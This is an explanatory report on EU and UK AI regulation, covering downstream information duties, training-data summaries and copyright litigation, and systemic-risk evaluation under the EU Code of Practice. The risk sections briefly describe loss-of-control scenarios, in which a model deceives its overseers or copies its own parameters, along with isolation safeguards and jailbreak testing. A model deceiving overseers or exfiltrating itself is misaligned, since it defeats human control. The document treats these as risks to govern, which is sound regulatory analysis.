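| Manage risks (Article 9) | Intended or prohibited uses | Risks the developer found, its safeguards and the scope of its tests |
| Govern data (Article 10) | Type and source of data, and how the developer processed it | Known gaps, data quality measures and results of bias checks |
| Ensure accuracy, robustness and security (Article 15) | Input limits and technical requirements | Performance figures, causes of errors and known vulnerabilities |
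| Keep logs (Article 12) | Nothing | Relevant logs from the developer's servers |
| Monitor the product and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Model name and version | Prompt warnings about new risks, updates and incidents elsewhere |

The company can fill some of these gaps itself. As Schnurr accepts, a company can in principle test the performance of its finished system without the supplier's help. To look for ethnic bias, for example, it could submit identical applications under different names and compare the scores. But if the scores differ, the test will not show whether the difference comes from the original training data, the developer's later fine-tuning or the company's own instructions. The developer must describe its measures against bias for the authorities, but the form does not require it to share that description with the company.

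The European Commission's *Article 25* requires a written agreement with suppliers, which the recruitment company could use to ask for bias results by group, notice before each model update and access to logs. The article does not specify exactly what a supplier must provide, so much will depend on negotiation. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but nobody has to use them.

Schnurr would limit requests to information that the company needs for a specific legal duty, but would allow broader requests where the supplier's product has more influence on the system's risks. Broader requests would help the recruitment company, since the model does the ranking. He worries that developers with many customers could face many speculative requests. He suggests publishing general facts, sharing performance data under confidentiality agreements and letting a trusted third party check the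 most sensitive material. A third party could confirm that the developer had tested for bias without revealing the developer's methods, but the company would not know how to correct a fault.

The protection of trade secrets is less certain here. Article 25(5) expressly preserves it for two other paragraphs but does not mention paragraph 4, which requires the written agreement. The Act's preamble says that suppliers' help should not compromise their trade secrets, and Schnurr relies on that passage. A court would probably give the passage some weight, but the omission of paragraph 4 gives the recruitment company an argument in negotiations.

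The company may also have no contract with the model's developer, for example if it buys access through a cloud service. Schnurr argues that Article 25(4) should then bind only the company's direct supplier, which would get the information from its own suppliers. This is practical, because the developer may not know that the recruitment tool exists. But Article 25(4) contains almost nothing about earlier suppliers, so the information could stop at the cloud service. The developer would still owe the company the basic information under Article 53. The CERRE think tank published Schnurr's paper in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and companies that supply AI to others would benefit from the narrower duty.

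If the company instead downloads an open model that qualifies for the exemption, it loses its right to the Annex XII information. The written-agreement rule still applies, because the rule's open-source exception excludes general-purpose models. The company would therefore need an agreement with a developer who may not know the company exists. Under Schnurr's reading, the company would not need this agreement if it had no direct contract with the developer about the tool.

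Different rules apply if an employer starts using an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants. Because the employer has changed the chatbot's intended purpose, it legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the 2026 amendments to Article 25, the chatbot's original provider must then supply adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, which is much closer to what the recruitment company needs. However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

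### British guidance and voluntary codes

No British law requires model developers to prepare technical documentation equivalent to the EU's or to give it to their business customers. The government's principle of "appropriate transparency and explainability" is addressed to regulators, so it does not bind developers or the organisations using their models.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed principles for foundation models after the review recorded in its *AI Foundation Models* (2023), and confirmed them in April 2024. Its *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase* describe transparency as giving consumers and businesses "the right information about the risks and limitations of models". The other principles are access, diversity, choice, fair dealing and accountability. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA said the principles remain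 relevant to AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The principles state what the CMA wants from the market and do not create a right to documents.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) warns businesses that they are responsible if their AI agent breaks consumer law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that this holds even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A British shop is therefore responsible if its refund agent misleads customers, although the shop has no statutory right to learn about the underlying model's known faults.

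Data protection law can bind both the developer and the user of a model, depending on who decides how to use personal data. In December 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published its conclusions from a consultation on generative AI. It told developers to explain more clearly how they use people's information, including data they collect from the web. The guidance interprets binding law, but developers owe the duty to the people whose data they use. A recruitment company can demand help with its data protection duties from a supplier that handles applicants' data on its behalf, but it cannot use that right to demand a general account of the model's training or performance.

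The closest UK counterpart to the EU's form is the government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). It covers developers and "system operators", the organisations that deploy their models. Developers who follow it must document their system's design and keep an audit trail. They should also share the documentation with operators and include training data sources, limitations, safeguards and possible failure modes. For data from the web, they should at least record the source and when they obtained it.

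Some of these recommendations would help the recruitment company more than Annex XII does. Under the British code, developers should share test findings with operators and must tell them about security threats the developers cannot fix. Developers should also supply what operators need to write user guidance on limitations and failure modes, according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new Code* (2025). An operator that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add safeguards. But the code concerns security, so its testing provisions do not clearly extend to issues like hiring bias. Even its "shall" provisions bind only organisations that choose to follow it.

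Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. Each record explains what the tool does, why the department uses it and how staff oversee it. The requirement is government policy, not statute, and applies only to departments, so they can obtain details from a model developer only if the developer volunteers them or a contract requires them.

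### How system cards compare

Many developers also publish a system card when they release a model. This report describes what the model can do, how it performed in safety tests and what safeguards the developer added. System cards developed from "model cards", short standard descriptions that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018. Neither the EU nor the UK requires a document in this form.

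A system card can include test results missing from the EU form but omit facts that the form requires. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card describing harmful outputs and the work to reduce them. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and details of how it built the dataset. Under the EU form, the AI Office would receive all of these, and downstream developers would receive a size range and a description of the data's sources and processing.

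Developers choose the tests and the level of detail in a system card, so two companies' models can be hard to compare. The EU form has fixed fields, and providers must keep it up to date, but most of its answers are brief descriptions that a customer cannot check. For the recruitment company, a card showing low bias on a general test would be useful evidence, but it would not show how the model ranks real job applications. The developer may also have run the tests on its own chatbot, with safeguards that are missing when another company connects to the model directly.

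A British recruitment company that also sells its tool in the EU can use the EU AI Act's downstream rights. A company that sells only in Britain can read the same system card as its European competitors, but getting any more information depends on its contract or the developer's goodwill.

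## Disclosure of training data and respect for copyright

The AI Act also requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law (Article 53(1)(c)) and to publish a summary of the content it used for training (Article 53(1)(d)). Anyone can read the summary, including people who suspect that a developer has used their work.

### Copying for training under EU law

Developers copy a great deal of material to train a model. They use crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically, to download text and images, which they then store, filter and run through the model. Copyright law generally requires the owner's permission for such copying unless an exception applies.

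For commercial developers in the EU, the main copyright exception is Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns. The exception does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right to mine the work, in machine-readable form if the work is online. Research organisations and cultural institutions have a separate exception that owners cannot opt out of.

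The 2019 Copyright Directive was adopted three years before ChatGPT's release, and some rights-holders argue that legislators never meant its text and data mining exception to cover generative AI. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act weakens that argument because it requires model providers to identify and respect reservations of rights made under Article 4 of the directive, which would make little sense if the exception did not cover training.

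According to the Act's preamble, a developer's copyright policy must meet EU standards wherever the training took place, so that developers gain no advantage by copying in a country with looser rules. But copyright is territorial, so if a company ignored European opt-outs while training in Virginia, the AI Office could object to its policy, yet an author might still be unable to sue in Europe over the copying.

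### How an owner opts out

Website owners usually opt out of training data collection through robots.txt, a text file on their site that lists crawlers by name and the pages each should avoid. A travel writer with her own blog, for example, can use the file to exclude crawlers that collect training data, but she needs to know their names. If she excludes every crawler, search engines may stop showing her blog.

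The file covers a website rather than a particular work, so if a newspaper reprints one of her articles, only the newspaper can opt out for that copy. Opting out also doesn't affect models already trained on her writing.

Courts are still working out what "machine-readable" means. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeal court ruled on a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that compiled a large public dataset of images. The photo agency's website terms included a ban on automated copying, written in ordinary English. The court held that the ban was not machine-readable by the technical standards of 2021, when LAION made its copy. The answer could differ for more recent copying, since language models can now read a website's terms.

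### What the Code adds

The Act's copyright duty is a single sentence. Providers that sign the Copyright chapter of the Code of Practice make more specific commitments:

- They write their copyright policy in one document and make named people or teams responsible for it. The chapter encourages them to publish a summary but does not require it.
- Their crawlers do not get around paywalls or similar barriers, and they avoid websites that courts or public authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently on a commercial scale.
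- Their crawlers obey robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs.
- They take proportionate technical steps to stop the model from reproducing protected training material unlawfully, and they prohibit infringing uses in their terms.
- They give rights-holders a contact point and deal with properly substantiated complaints within a reasonable time.

The crawling commitments cover a signatory's own crawlers and those that work on its behalf. They do not clearly cover a dataset that someone else has already scraped and put online. The chapter only encourages companies that run search engines to ensure that opting out of training does not harm a site's place in search results.

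The commitment on outputs may soon matter more. In a non-binding opinion, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

### The public summary, part by part

Providers must write the summary using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They must publish it on their website, and everywhere they distribute the model, by the day the model reaches the EU market.

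The first part identifies the provider and the model and describes the data as a whole, including its languages, types of content and latest date of collection. The provider reports the amount of each kind of data by ticking one of three boxes. For text, the boxes are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so the middle box covers a ten-thousandfold range. The example model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would fall in the top box. The boxes divide at 1 million and 1 billion for images, and at 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video.

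The second part lists the sources, and the detail required varies greatly between them.

| Source | What the provider must publish | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with links where available; a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights-holders | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Who licensed it, and which works |
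| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
| Data scraped by or for the provider | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; dates; types of website; the most heavily scraped domains | Other domains; individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' conversations with its models or data from its other services, and which services | How much it used |
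| Synthetic data | Names of the models on the market that generated it; information about any other models used | The generated material |
| Anything else, such as books the provider scanned | A description in prose | Titles and authors |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the provider used. If a provider took 10 trillion tokens from public datasets, the threshold would be 300 billion. The provider would not have to name a collection of 250 billion tokens, roughly the text of two million novels.

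A provider must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large provider that scraped 20 million domains would list 2 million of them, and a small one would list 1,000.

A larger gap is that the domain list does not cover public datasets compiled by third parties, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. A provider that trained on Common Crawl names the archive, links to it and describes in general terms how it chose the parts it used. Two developers could therefore train on the same pages, but only the one that scraped them itself would publish any domains.

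The entries on synthetic data are meant to close another loophole. Without them, a developer could train one model on a source it did not want to disclose, then train a second model on the first one's output and report only the output. The European Commission therefore asks for a general description of the first model's training data, if the provider knows it and rights-holders may need it.

In the third part, the provider describes how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. The summary need not cover material that a product looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on it. The summary may therefore not mention that a chatbot fetches and paraphrases a news site's articles every day.

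If a provider trains the model further, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data make a material difference.

### Why the template stops where it does

The Act requires only a "summary", which its preamble says should be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed". The European Commission concluded that it could not demand a list of individual works. It also wanted to protect trade secrets, since developers compete partly on their choice and proportions of training data. This is why the template uses broad size ranges and does not ask for the exact mix of sources.

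The Commission sets the lightest disclosure requirements for licensed data because, it reasons, the rights-holders are parties to the contracts and already know about them. This is true of a publisher that signed a deal but much less true of its authors, who may have learned of the deal from the press or not at all.

The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template properly, but it will not investigate whether the provider used a particular work. Rights-holders have to pursue that themselves, through mediation or the courts.

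### What a writer could learn from a summary

A summary is most useful when the datasets behind it are public. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, published a summary for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model, in the Commission's format. It trained the model mainly on public datasets, including FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value. Each entry includes the page's web address, so the Lisbon writer could search the dataset for her blog. A match would be strong evidence that Hugging Face had used her work, though not proof, because developers often train on only a sample of a dataset.

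She would learn far less about a commercial model whose developer did its own scraping. The newspaper that reprinted her article would probably appear in the domain list, since large sites supply a lot of text, but this would show only that the developer had used something from the newspaper, not necessarily her article. Her small blog would probably be missing even if the developer had scraped it. If her publisher had licensed her books, she would see only that the developer had some licensed text.

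The collection dates could help a writer more than the domain list. If she opted out in March 2024 and the crawler stopped in January, the developer did not ignore her opt-out. If it kept collecting until December, she has reason to ask questions. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rights-holders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a domain missing from the list. But providers can refuse, and she would then need a court to order disclosure.

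### The argument over detail

Rights-holders complain that a summary at this level of detail does not let most individuals find out whether a developer used their work. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to the UK Parliament, Phelan asks for disclosure detailed enough for creators to identify the use of their work, enforce their rights and negotiate licences. The EU template comes closest to providing this for owners of large websites. Photographers, illustrators and freelance journalists, whose work is spread across other people's sites, get much less from it.

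Developers object that a full list of their training data would reveal their methods to competitors and would be unworkable because there is so much data. A training set of 15 trillion tokens would fill 15 billion pages at 1,000 tokens a page. Copyright arises without registration in Europe, so no database matches those pages with their copyright owners, and one page may contain work by several people.

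The scale of training data is a strong argument against requiring a list of works and owners, but a weak one against requiring a search tool, because a developer that keeps the web addresses it scraped can look up a domain without knowing who owns anything on it. Trade secrecy is also a weaker objection to a search tool, since telling one blogger that a crawler visited her site reveals almost nothing about the overall mix of training data. A competitor could try to reconstruct the list of scraped sites through thousands of queries, but the developer could limit searches to people who show that they control the domain. The Commission's voluntary request procedure already works roughly like this. Making it compulsory would help owners of small websites without exposing much of the developer's method, but it would not help people whose work appears on sites they do not control.

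### British law and the Getty case

The UK has no equivalent of Article 4 of the EU Copyright Directive. Its text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected works in the UK to train a commercial model generally needs permission. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines copying to include storing a work electronically. On paper, UK law protects rights-holders better than EU law does because they need not opt out, but in practice they have to show that the copying took place in the UK.

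Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Getty alleged that Stability had scraped millions of its photographs without consent. According to the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Getty had dropped the claim about training by the end of the trial in June 2025 because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. It also dropped a claim about infringing images because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

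The judge later formally dismissed the training claim. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she notes that Getty pursued the claim "all the way to closing submissions" at vast expense, and that Getty attributed its decision to drop it partly to what witnesses said in court. Few individual authors could afford to take a claim that far.

Getty's remaining copyright claim did not depend on where the training took place. British law prohibits importing an "infringing copy", which includes an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model was such an article, though it did not argue that the model contained any of its photographs.

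The judge accepted that the law could apply to something intangible, since people now store electronic copies in the cloud. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work. Stable Diffusion's parameters had "never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025). Getty won only on part of its trade mark claim, which concerned generated images bearing its watermarks.

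A week later, a Munich court reached a different result in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. It held that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. The two rulings can largely be reconciled, because GEMA could show that the model reproduced its lyrics almost word for word, while Getty did not claim memorisation.

If the British ruling stands, a developer can avoid UK copyright claims over training by copying the material abroad, provided that the finished model does not store it. The blog TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* calls it ironic that Britain's strict law has this effect, and suggests that a broader copyright exception would bring training to the UK, where rights-holders could sue. But the exception would make much of that training lawful, so rights-holders could sue only when a developer broke its conditions,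 for example by ignoring an opt-out.

The case also shows the limits of disclosure. Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry* reports that Getty called for stronger transparency rules after the ruling. But Getty's training claim lacked evidence of where the copying took place, and the EU template has no field for that. A British disclosure law meant to help people sue in British courts would need to cover the location of the copying as well as the sources of the data.

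The judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she called a novel and important point on which reasonable lawyers may differ. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026. According to Complete Music Update's *Judgement in Getty's UK lawsuit against Stability underscores growing gap*, a win for Getty would make claims possible over models on the British market, wherever their developers trained them. A win would not revive the claims Getty abandoned, so the courts would still not have decided how British law applies to training in the UK.

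### The fight over transparency in Parliament

The government had proposed to change the law well before the trial. A consultation that opened in December 2024 offered four options: leaving the law alone, requiring licences in all cases, a broad data mining exception, or an exception with an opt-out and transparency duties. Ministers preferred the last, which resembled the EU's approach. The consultation drew 11,520 responses, according to *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026). Among people who used the online questionnaire, about 3% supported the government's preferred option and 88% wanted licences in all cases. Creative organisations had campaigned hard for responses, so these figures reflect the strength of creators' feelings rather than public opinion.

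The House of Lords tried to add a disclosure duty to an unrelated bill on the use of data. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, led the push for amendments that would have made ministers require AI developers to reveal which copyright works they had used. Peers voted for one version by 272 to 125 in May 2025. The government argued that it should not legislate before it had finished analysing the consultation. It had a large majority in the Commons, where MPs repeatedly removed the amendments.

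The Lords eventually gave way in return for a promise of reports. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, passed on 19 June, put no disclosure duty on developers, but it required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment (section 135) and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development (section 136) within nine months.

The UK Government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 18 March 2026. The report considered the four options, but ministers adopted none of them and no longer preferred the opt-out exception. Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, wrote that the government had "essentially binned all of its options" and would wait to see how litigation, the economy and other countries' rules developed. The impact assessment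 gave only an illustration of likely costs and benefits and identified where more evidence was needed.

The government also announced a review of how creators can control the use of their work online, including best practice on disclosing training data. In August 2026, after more than 10,000 people had signed Phelan's petition, the business department replied that the review would help determine whether a statutory duty was appropriate. It added that any such duty would have to give creators useful information and be workable and proportionate for developers.

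That summer's government reorganisation left it unclear who would decide. On 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister to ask which minister and department now led on AI and copyright, and when the review would appear. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she requested answers by 30 October.

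## Risk assessment and model evaluation under EU law

Providers of models with systemic risk must do more than document them. They must also find out how dangerous the models are and act on the results. *Article 55* of the AI Act sets out these duties in a few lines:

- Evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and carry out and document adversarial testing (Article 55(1)(a)).
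- Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that come from the model's development, release or use (Article 55(1)(b)).
- Give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity (Article 55(1)(d)).

The article also requires providers to report serious incidents.

The cybersecurity duty is mainly meant to prevent theft of a model's parameters. A thief can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

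The Act does not list the risks that a provider must test for or say how much risk is too much. Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, adds that providers should evaluate a model, particularly before it first goes on the market, through internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". More detailed guidance is in the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter, which providers may rely on until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

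### An example: notification and the safety framework

Suppose a company in Rotterdam has signed the Code and plans to train the 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On 1 February 2027, it books the chips and learns that training will cross the systemic-risk threshold. It wants to release the model on 4 October. The notification deadline below comes from the Act itself, and the other deadlines come from the European Commission's published text of the chapter.

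| What must exist | Who receives it | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification with a compute estimate | Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will cross the threshold | 15 February 2027 |
| Approved safety framework | The company's own management | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release | 15 March 2027 |
| Unredacted copy of the framework | AI Office | Five business days after approval | 22 March 2027 |
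| Full risk assessment and a decision that the risks are acceptable | AI Office, as part of the model report | Before release | Before 4 October 2027 |
| Model report | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | 4 or 25 October 2027 |
| Updated model report | AI Office | At least every six months for the company's most capable models | 4 April 2028 |
| Review of the framework | AI Office, if the framework changes | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is cause | 4 October 2028 |
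| Supporting records | AI Office, on request | Keep for at least ten years after release | Until 4 October 2037 |

The safety framework contains the company's rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough. It defines risk tiers and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It also gives the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. During training, the company must run quick tests at points the framework specifies, for example each time the compute used doubles. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the Code, shows what such a document can look like.

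Because of the early deadline, the Rotterdam company must commit to its tiers in March, months before it has a finished model to test. This makes it harder to choose thresholds to suit the model's results. The company can revise the framework later, but it must keep a log that explains each change.

The framework must also say who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives providers a detailed checklist for this part, where it sees the greatest need for clarification. The Code presumes that a large company complies if it divides the work in four:

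- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates.
- Another executive, who must not run research or products, supports and monitors them.
- An audit function checks whether the arrangements are adequate and informs the board.

The Rotterdam company's head of research could therefore not also be its chief risk officer.

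### Identifying the risks

Signatories must always assess four risks, whatever they intend the model to do:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for someone with little training to obtain or build such a weapon.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model reliably, for example because it deceives them or copies itself.
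- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on power grids and other critical systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, for example by deceiving them or targeting them with personalised messages.

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power. To count as systemic, a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and be able to spread at scale. Harms that much weaker models also cause, such as occasional bad cooking advice, would not qualify.

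For each systemic risk, the company describes scenarios in which the harm could occur. In one cyber scenario, a criminal gang might use the model to find flaws in hospital software and attack hundreds of hospitals at once. The company then gathers outside information, such as records of past attacks and expert interviews. It tests the model, works out the steps that lead to the harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

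Under the Code, companies can express the estimate as a probability and a sum in euros, or as a single word such as "moderate". Two companies could both report a moderate risk and mean very different things by it.

### What the Code demands of an evaluation

An evaluation must be rigorous. Its result must be accurate within the test, which requires enough samples, repeated runs and questions that were not in the training data. The result must also provide evidence of how the model behaves in real use, and other researchers must be able to reproduce it.

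Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. At a minimum, they must match the skill and resources of the people likely to misuse the model, and give it the tools it will have in real products. For the hospital scenario, they would therefore need to do more than quiz the model about computer security. They would need to give it hacking tools, plenty of time to reason and repeated attempts, and perhaps fine-tune it for the task. They should also have a version with as few safeguards as possible, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

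If the company's case for release depends on safeguards, the evaluation must test those too, including against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around them). The Code also requires some open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour.

The testing team needs technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. A doctorate, a published test method or three years of relevant work is a sign of such expertise. The team must also have enough computing power, access to the model and time. Under the European Commission's text, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

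### Independent external evaluators

Under the Code, qualified outsiders must evaluate the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. They must have adequate access, information and time, and must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The company must not control their conclusions, and it may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

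If the Rotterdam company advertises for evaluators for 20 business days and then gives them 20 business days to test, it needs eight weeks. It would have to publish the advertisement by 9 August 2027, or earlier if it wants time to negotiate contracts and respond to the findings.

The first of two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. For example, the company can skip external testing for cyber risk on a later, smaller and cheaper version of its model if that version creates no materially different attack scenario, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from immaterial increases) and has no other known feature that would make it materially more dangerous. The company must make this comparison separately for each risk. It also needs detailed knowledge of the older model, so it could not normally use a competitor's closed model as the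 reference.

Models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through its assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to believe their risks are unacceptable. This leniency does not help developers of new frontier models, because those models will usually score much higher than models from early 2025.

The second exception applies if the company looks for evaluators early, for example by advertising for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified. It may then go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter more, because few organisations can do the work. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as even smaller than the AI Office's own small team.

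The AI Office is trying to define who qualifies as an independent external evaluator. In July 2026 it presented specialists from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on expertise and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A public score would make it harder for a developer to choose a friendly but weak evaluator, or to claim that it could not find a good one.

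The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, announces a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation". Under this approach, outside evaluators would work with a developer for an extended period and have much the same access to its staff, systems and documents as employees do. They could examine models the developer uses only internally and records of how those models behave. The AI Office has not yet decided how much evaluators should see or when a developer could delay or redact their findings. The current Code does not require embedded evaluation.

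The Code's rule on external testing is stricter than the wording of the Act, whose preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing". A provider that has not signed the Code could argue that thorough internal testing is enough. The AI Office could reply that the Act also requires state-of-the-art evaluation, which for the most dangerous capabilities now includes external testing.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

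For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the current model has reached, so that the framework still works when the model improves. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The company must also add a safety margin. Suppose it sets a biological tier at the point where volunteers without laboratory training can complete 50% of a harmless substitute task with the model's help, and in the test they complete 43%. A margin of ten percentage points would lower the threshold to 40%, so the company would have to treat the tier as reached and apply the tier's safeguards.

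The Code requires the margin to be appropriate and to allow for tests that miss some of the model's abilities, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that fail. It does not set the size of the margin.

If the company finds any individual risk or the overall risk unacceptable, it may not further develop, use or release the model. It must add safeguards, limit access or hold the model back, and then repeat the assessment.

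### Safeguards against misuse and theft

The European Commission's text lets companies choose their safety measures, but those measures must withstand deliberate attack. A company can filter training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what users ask or give early access only to people it has vetted. The choice depends on how the company releases the model. A filter on the Rotterdam company's servers protects a model that customers use over the internet, but not one whose parameters people can download and run themselves.

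The company must state which attackers its security measures are meant to keep out. These must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such a group as comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one attack. It does not expressly name foreign intelligence services, but the company must also plan for any other attackers it expects, and a developer of a leading model would find it hard to argue that it expects no attacks from governments.

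The Code lists detailed measures, including a register of every copy of the parameters, strong encryption, background checks on staff and access reviews at least every six months. A company may replace these with others that achieve the same aim. The Code's "insider threats" include the model itself, so the company must also run it in isolated environments that make it harder for the model to copy its own parameters elsewhere.

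A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. The company may also stop protecting a model once it has published the parameters or securely deleted them.

### The model report and release

In the model report, the company must explain to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. The report includes all relevant test results, the methods and scoring rules, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can use the examples to check what a score means, and it can ask for more. The report also covers the safeguards, any available reports by external evaluators, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

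Smaller companies may give less detail. Any signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly provides an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The Rotterdam company's interim report would have to give the reasons for release and describe any developments that change the wider risk picture, such as a new training method that makes models much more capable.

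The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model's release. If the Rotterdam company delivers the report on 4 October, customers can start using the model the same day, before anyone at the AI Office has read the report. The Office can raise objections, but by then the model may already be in thousands of products. If the company has published the model's parameters, no regulator can recall every copy.

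### Monitoring and later updates

After release, the company must watch for signs that its assessment was wrong. It can collect users' reports, pay people who find flaws, follow discussions of misuse on public forums and analyse how people use the model. If it runs its own chatbot on the model, it must monitor the model there too. It must also take account of serious incidents, which it has to report separately.

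Unless the model counts as similarly safe, an adequate number of independent evaluators must have free access to its most capable version. They must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the written reasoning the model produces before it answers. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

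The company must update the model report if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. For example, suppose the company gives the model a new tool in January 2028 that lets the model run programs on other computers. The October tests would not cover what the model can do with that tool. If the change materially affects the risks, the company must complete a new assessment and update the report before it releases the tool. It must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

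The company also needs to update its report on each of its most capable models every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe for every risk.

### What the public can read

The company publishes only summaries of its framework and model report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary of a model report must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment in general terms. The company does not have to publish this summary for a similarly safe model.

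This leaves the company considerable discretion. An outside researcher might learn that the Rotterdam company considers the biological risk acceptable, but only the AI Office would know that volunteers scored 43% against a threshold of 50%.

### Who has signed, and how others can comply

Most of the large Western developers have signed the whole Code. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety work matches the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has made the same commitments on systemic risk as the full signatories.

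The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 by September. Eight lesser-known companies were no longer on the list, AI Studio Delta had joined, and the large developers remained. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not on the September 2026 list.

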